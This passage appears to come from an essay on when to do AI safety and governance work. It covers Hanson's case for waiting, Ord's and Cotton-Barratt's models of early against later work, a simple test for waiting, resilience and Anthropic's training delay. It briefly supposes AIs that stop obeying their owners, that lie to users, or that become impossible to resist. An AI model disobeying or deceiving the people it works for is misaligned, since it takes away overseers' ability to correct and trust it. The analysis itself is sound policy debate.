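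Amodei's case for slowing down also depends on what people can learn from early AIs. He thinks slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when the models were so limited that studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes one or two extra years of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

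But working on early AIs involves more than aligning them. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to track how much influence people still have, for example by measuring what fraction of major corporate decisions AIs make. The best time to start is while people still make most of those decisions, because later measurements will mean little without an early one for comparison.

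## When waiting is the right choice

Someone who thinks early AIs are dangerous can still believe that work on superintelligence should wait. Waiting makes sense if people will do the work so much better later that the improvement outweighs the risk of being too late. That balance differs from task to task, so someone can be right to postpone one kind of work and wrong to postpone another.

### Hanson's case

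Robin Hanson has argued for waiting since long before AI became a commercial success. In his 2019 conversation with AI Impacts, he agreed that AI would eventually deserve a lot of effort, because it would be a large part of the world, but he thought it was too early for most of it.

One reason to wait was that people would know more later. Nobody in 2019 knew what structure advanced AI would have, how it would fit into the economy or on what terms businesses would buy it. A safety researcher who guessed wrong could spend years on a problem that never came up. Waiting would also save resources, a point Hanson returned to in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, a 2022 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argued that money invested now would pay for far more analysis later. At a return of 5% a year after inflation, for example, $1 million grows to about $2.7 million in 20 years.

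Hanson also thought that useful safety work nearly always starts from a concrete design and almost never succeeds with an abstract description. Engineers planning a nuclear power plant ask what would happen if this pipe burst, that strut broke, or both. Most of those failures never occur, but the engineers can study them because they have a particular plant to examine. Most technologies also go wrong often and on a small scale. A car crash kills few people, so society could wait to see some crashes before working out how to prevent them.

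Finally, Hanson worried that if people heard for decades that dangerous AI was about to arrive, they might not listen when it did. Enthusiasts had been announcing for 50 years that it was time to colonise space, and the public had learned to ignore them. If a pipe holds, an engineer who warned that it could burst keeps her credibility, unless she said it would burst next month. Hanson thought 100 careful experts could get the tone right, but not with 100,000 fans shouting alongside them.

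He wanted some people to work on AI risk, since somebody always has to ask whether the time has come and know enough to answer. He thought a dozen might be enough, or perhaps 100 if their ideas were also useful in other subjects. He objected more to how much AI risk dominated the thinking of people who cared about the distant future. He wanted them to divide their attention among possible futures roughly according to probability, with some extra for those with extreme consequences.

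The 2022 post explains why Hanson was fairly relaxed about losing control of an AI. If a taxi company's scheduling AI stopped sending cars to passengers, the company would notice quickly and replace it. An AI in charge of a company or army could do substantial damage before anyone stopped it, but owners and governments have long experience with managers and generals who stop obeying. Hanson thought the usual protections mostly worked, that rival AIs would keep each other in check, and that liability insurance could cover harm to bystanders. These protections work only if the harms are small enough for an insurer to pay for and the rivals don't join forces.

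Hanson accepted that people would have to start now if a single AI might become overwhelmingly powerful without warning, but he expected progress to be too smooth for that. The 2022 post ends with the question of why people who also doubt that scenario still treat AI risk as a priority.

### A century to spare

Hanson's advice assumed that human-level AI was at least a century away. When the interviewers suggested building up a field of AI safety researchers, he asked them to imagine telling people in the year 1000 to deal with social media addiction or nuclear war. A school of nuclear strategy founded then would have had no nuclear weapons to study for more than nine centuries. He concluded that people should start building a field when the time left before they need it roughly matches the time it takes to build.

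The same rule leads to a different conclusion when the wait is shorter. Someone worrying about atomic bombs in 1935 would have been ten years early, which is about the right lead time for training physicists and diplomats. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord recalls meeting Allan Dafoe ten years earlier, when Dafoe was trying to found a field called "AI governance" and Ord didn't know what the phrase meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. If a field takes about ten years to build, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts see roughly a one-in-five chance of AGI within 13 years, then by Hanson's rule the work should already have started. Someone who expects another 30 years between AGI and superintelligence could still follow the rule and wait to work on superintelligence.

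Some of Hanson's other conditions have also changed. Researchers now have working models to take apart. For early AIs, this largely answers his point about concrete designs, but it answers it less well for superintelligence, whose design may be quite different. He had also suggested tracking how close AI was, so that people would know when to start, and METR and Epoch AI now do much of that. Hanson had been studying US data on automation in about 800 kinds of job. Automation had followed much the same pattern for 20 years, with almost no effect on wages or employment. He acknowledged that such data would show when AI was already changing the economy but would help little in deciding whether to act early.

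Hanson did not bring his forecast forward much in the following years. In the later post quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expected the world economy to enter its next great transition "sometime in the next few centuries", if past trends continued. He wrote the post before AI began proving famous theorems.

He does favour some early preparation. On Overcoming Bias, he has proposed insurance against robots taking most jobs, which could pay out, for example, if the proportion of people in the labour force fell from above 35% to below 10% in under ten years. A seller would split a share in a broad investment fund into two claims, one paying out if that happens and the other if it doesn't. If the market thought the event had a 5% chance, a worker might pay about $5 for a claim on $100 of assets, and an investor would buy the other claim for about $95. Workers could start buying straight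 away, because nobody needs to know how the robots will work or when they will come.

### What to do early

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord tried to work out which work is better done early and which is better done late. Existential risks are those that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He agreed with Hanson that people are "nearsighted" about distant threats. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may discover that a different part of the problem mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought specific research done in 2014 could plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

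For other tasks, he thought earlier work was more valuable. A movement heading in the wrong direction wastes less effort if it changes course early. A student who takes a degree at 20 has longer to use it than one who takes it at 50. New members recruit others, and Ord thought an hour of early recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of work later. He estimated that setting direction or producing growth was perhaps ten times as valuable as ordinary work. He also warned that a movement may lose its original values or fall apart if it grows too fast.

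Some work has to happen in sequence, however many people do it. Builders, for example, have to finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. Ord was least sure how much this mattered, because the examples he knew from business involved delays of a couple of years at most. It may matter more for an international treaty on AI, where governments would have to agree on what to measure, develop equipment to measure it and test that equipment on each other before relying on it.

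In 2014, Ord recommended spending the next decade mostly on setting direction, improving skills and growing, and leaving more of the direct research until later. He relied on a survey in which the median expert expected roughly human-level AI by 2040. That decade is over, so by his reasoning direct research should now get a larger share of the effort. Even in 2014 he allowed for some direct research, partly to find out whether the risk was real and partly because a movement with nothing concrete to show would struggle to keep its members.

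Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made a stronger case for direct work on dangers that might come early. If AI arrives in 60 years, a great many people will have had time to work on its safety. If it arrives in ten, few will have, so each extra person makes more difference. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, assumed that the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty rises by the same amount each time the total work on it doubles. An extra hour is then worth half as much on a problem that receives twice the work. He compared an hour spent preparing for AI within 20 years ("soon") with one spent preparing for AI 20 to 70 years away ("later"):

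value of soon work / value of later work = (p_soon / p_later) × (n_soon / n_later) × (r_later / r_soon)

Here p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant today's work will be, and r is the total work the problem will receive before anyone needs the answer. Researchers at the institute gave estimates with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10 for the three ratios. Their product is 3.3, so by these estimates preparing for early AI was about three times as valuable, even though the researchers thought early AI less than a quarter as likely.

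Cotton-Barratt also tried a model in which work on a problem attracts more work, so that effort grows exponentially until the deadline. An early deadline then brings no special advantage, and the comparison depends on how much work each problem has received so far. The median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 and makes work on later AI about 1.5 times as valuable as work on early AI. He expected the truth to be somewhere between the models.

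The estimates varied widely. Combining everyone's lowest figure for each ratio in the original model gives 0.12, and combining the highest gives 153, so the factor of three is very imprecise. The reasoning behind it is more useful, and also applies to the interval between AGI and superintelligence in the timeline argument. If superintelligence follows AGI within two years, far less safety work will get done in between than if it takes 30. The short interval therefore deserves more preparation than its probability alone would suggest.

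It is hard to recruit people to prepare for AI arriving early. If the chance of that is 1%, the people who prepared will seem to have wasted their time 99 times out of 100. Cotton-Barratt suspected that fear of looking silly would deter people from this work.

### A test for waiting

A little arithmetic helps in comparing these considerations. Suppose an hour of work done later is worth m hours done now, and q is the probability that the later hour comes too late to help. Waiting wins only if:

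m × (1 − q) > 1

If m is 3, waiting is better as long as q is below two thirds. If m is 1.5, waiting is better only if q is below one third. m has to include everything that makes later work better or worse, such as new knowledge, improved tools, growth in savings and lost opportunities.

| Kind of work | m | Waiting wins if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| Specific research on an unknown future design | 10 | 90% |
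| Research that better AI models would make much easier | 3 | 67% |
| Writing rules for testing new models | 1.5 | 33% |
| Recruiting and training researchers | 0.1 | never |

The top and bottom rows roughly follow Ord's judgements in 2014, and the values of m in the middle rows are invented. On these figures, it would be sensible to wait for a better idea of a superintelligence's design while hiring the people who will study it.

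Forecasters can disagree about q and still agree about whether to delay most tasks. In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought together Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI who has long expected slower progress. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would make AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Suppose such an explosion would make a piece of work useless. At 20%, putting the work off until 2029 makes sense if m is above 1.25. At 50%, m has to be above 2. Moving from 20% to 50% therefore changes the advice only for tasks with an m between 1.25 and 2. Both thought civilisation needed a workable plan whichever of them was right.

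The falling cost of AI labour is now one of the best reasons to wait. The agents in Chen and colleagues' experiments already cost far less per hour than human researchers. Anyone who can save their money until agents can do a job may get many times more of it done. This applies mainly to jobs whose results a computer can score, and much less to choosing which problems matter or persuading a parliament to act.

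Savings can also disappear. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* named the FTX Foundation as one of the funders with a crucial role. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind the foundation, went bankrupt in November 2022. The study concluded that funders should probably be spending more immediately. It estimated that funding in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, grew about 37% a year from 2015 to 2021. On Cotton-Barratt's assumptions, growth like that makes early money more valuable, because each dollar adds less as total funding grows.

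The test needs adjusting when work begun today might also be late. Ord's example is a book, which takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have much effect. He thinks there is a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years, so a book begun now keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. If a book begun five years from now had a 60% chance of being in time, it would have to be at least a third better than one begun today to justify waiting, since 0.8 / 0.6 is about 1.33.

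A larger adjustment comes from Cotton-Barratt's point that work is worth more when the deadline is early. Let k be how many times more valuable an hour done now is if the deadline comes early than if it comes late. The condition becomes:

m × (1 − q) > k × q + (1 − q)

If k is 1, this is the same as the simple test. If k is 10, the median estimate of how much more work the later problem would receive, the threshold for a task with an m of 3 falls from two thirds to one sixth. For a task with an m of 1.5, it falls from one third to about 5%. Many more people work on AI safety now than in 2015, so k may well be lower today, but even a k of 3 lowers the threshold for the first task to 40%.

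A small team can begin work on a problem early while funders hold back most of the money, because the first few people usually learn the most per hour. This is close to Hanson's view that some group should always be asking whether the time has come.

Ord doubts that q will become clear before the events themselves, which makes it harder to decide. His median for transformative AI is 2038, but his 80% range runs from three to 100 years. He compares a government that picks a convenient date to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Ord wants governments to prepare more for an early date. But he thinks people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take five years or more to produce results, because so many of them expect AI to arrive sooner.

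He gives another reason for caution about very detailed early plans. If transformative AI comes in 2035, the leading companies, the design of the models and the governments in power may all differ from today's. Work that depends on those details benefits from waiting, while a trained researcher or a well-run institution can adapt.

### Leaving problems to a superintelligence

If alignment succeeds, later workers may include a superintelligence, and m could then be in the thousands for some problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that an aligned superintelligence could solve many problems, but they argue against working only on alignment. They describe three circumstances in which people shouldn't count on a superintelligence.

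Some challenges arrive before superintelligence can help with them. A superintelligence built in 2035 would be too late to stop an engineered pandemic in 2030, and a dictator who used obedient AIs to seize power in 2031 might decide how it was used. In these cases q is close to 1, so even an enormous m is no help.

For other challenges, superintelligence arrives in time to help, but after the best opportunity to act has passed. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect races to claim resources in space. Countries might agree to share those resources while none of them knows who will get there first. Once one country has the rockets and factories, it has much less reason to share. Even if a superintelligence then drafted a perfect treaty, that country could refuse to sign it. It would probably also be easier to agree on how to treat digital minds that deserve moral consideration before companies owned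 billions of them.

People can also affect who gets superintelligent help, and when, through choices they make before a superintelligence can advise on them. Suppose a president's office has an excellent AI adviser a year before the courts and the legislature do. Even if the adviser is perfectly aligned with its user, the other branches would struggle that year to check what the president did with it. Laws about access could prevent this, and so could training officials to use AI advice before they urgently need it. Developers could also build tools for negotiating or detecting weapons sooner than they otherwise would.

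Many problems can still safely wait for superintelligence. Nobody needs to design an interstellar spacecraft now, since a superintelligence would do it far better and a few decades' delay would rule out very little. Alignment is an exception, because somebody has to align the superintelligence first, even if weaker AIs do much of the work.

### Whether the worry crowds out present harms

Another argument for waiting is that worry about superintelligence distracts people from harm that AI is already doing, such as discrimination, misinformation and fraud. Andrew Ng similarly complained that fear of killer AI was misdirecting policy makers. More recently, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, writes that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco centres on an intelligence explosion. He doubts that this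 is the right discussion to have.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the complaint in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three survey experiments with a total of 10,800 people, and registered their plans in advance so that they couldn't choose an analysis to suit the results. Some participants read headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them more.

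This is good evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of worry, so that fear of extinction pushes out concern about biased software. People can worry about both, but committees and foundations have limited time and money. A parliamentary committee with one free afternoon can't hold two hearings, and a foundation can't give the same money to two projects. Hanson's complaint was about time, since he thought people who think seriously about the future were spending time on AI that they could have spent on other possibilities. The experiments did not measure how committees or foundations divide their time and money, and a few headlines can't reproduce the effect of years of news coverage.

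How much present and future harms compete for funding also depends on the project. A method for catching an AI that lies to its users could help customers now and the overseers of more capable models later. Research on how a superintelligence might reason about other superintelligences would do less to help victims of fraud. Funders choosing between present and future harms can check how much each project would help with both, instead of assuming that all money spent on one is taken from the other.

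### Resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would put much of the effort into making society harder to damage. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world without resembling a separate species. They expect its largest effects to take decades, because businesses and public services have to reorganise before they can use it fully.

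Narayanan and Kapoor define resilience as the ability to limit harm and recover from it. Resilience is useful even if the people who build it are wrong about how AI will develop. Better computer security, for example, helps whether the attacker is a criminal, a criminal with an AI or an AI acting alone. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast resilience with trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They think that if AI turns out to be a normal technology, drastic measures against superintelligence could make things worse by concentrating power and leaving everyone dependent on a few companies.

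Kapoor and Narayanan updated their position in November 2026 in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, written with Rishi Bommasani. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. They see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended work. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that superintelligence would follow. They also want institutional reform, and call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

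By the test for waiting, much of this work belongs in the same category as recruitment and training, because institutions take years to change and the changes stay useful. So although Kapoor and his colleagues give less weight to superintelligence than Yudkowsky or Kokotajlo do, they are not recommending that governments wait.

People who take superintelligence more seriously often want some of the same things. In *Import AI 473*, Clark (2026) describes a paper by the research organisation RAND on how the United States should approach an uncertain path to superintelligence. RAND recommends spending money now to keep options open. It wants the government to track the computing power behind advanced AI, develop technology for verifying international agreements, and prepare emergency plans. It also wants citizens and companies to be better able to respond to disruption. The economist Roger Myerson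 (2026) is more concerned with political power. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, he warns that AI could concentrate power globally and undermine political institutions unless people strengthen their local foundations. He wants people to study such harms before it is too late to avert them.

The main difficulty for Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan is that AI research may not depend much on the slow organisations they have in mind. A hospital may need years to approve a new system and retrain its staff, but an AI company can use its newest model to help build the next one within days. An intelligence explosion could therefore begin inside a few companies while most other organisations were still learning to use last year's software. Their answer rests partly on the gap between checkable and open-ended work, since AI research needs both. Epoch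 AI's tests of office work and invention support that answer, but METR's finding at Anthropic suggests that AI research is speeding up anyway.

Resilience also has a limit. A country can recover from a cyberattack that shuts its banks for a week, but by definition nobody could resist a godlike AI. Stronger defences might delay the point when AI becomes impossible to resist, as Collier hoped, but people may not be able to improve them fast enough if godlike AIs soon follow the early ones. Early work on resilience is worthwhile, but it isn't a good reason to put off work on alignment.

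### Delaying the AI instead

People have to guess at the deadline, but developers can also try to postpone it. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January. As an experiment, the company would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

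The median forecast in the AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) was that a six-week delay in Anthropic's training would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research is continuing, and its competitors have not stopped training. On that estimate, one company's pause hardly changes the chance that safety work elsewhere will come too late.

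The delay may still be worth having for the work done in the meantime. Even if the 100 or more people whom Anthropic was moving to safety and security all went back after six weeks, they would have done about 12 years of work, and a flaw they found in that time could matter more than two or three days. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that Amodei's essay announcing these steps also set out five things that AI legislation should include. Legislation could apply to Anthropic's American competitors as well, which a voluntary delay cannot.
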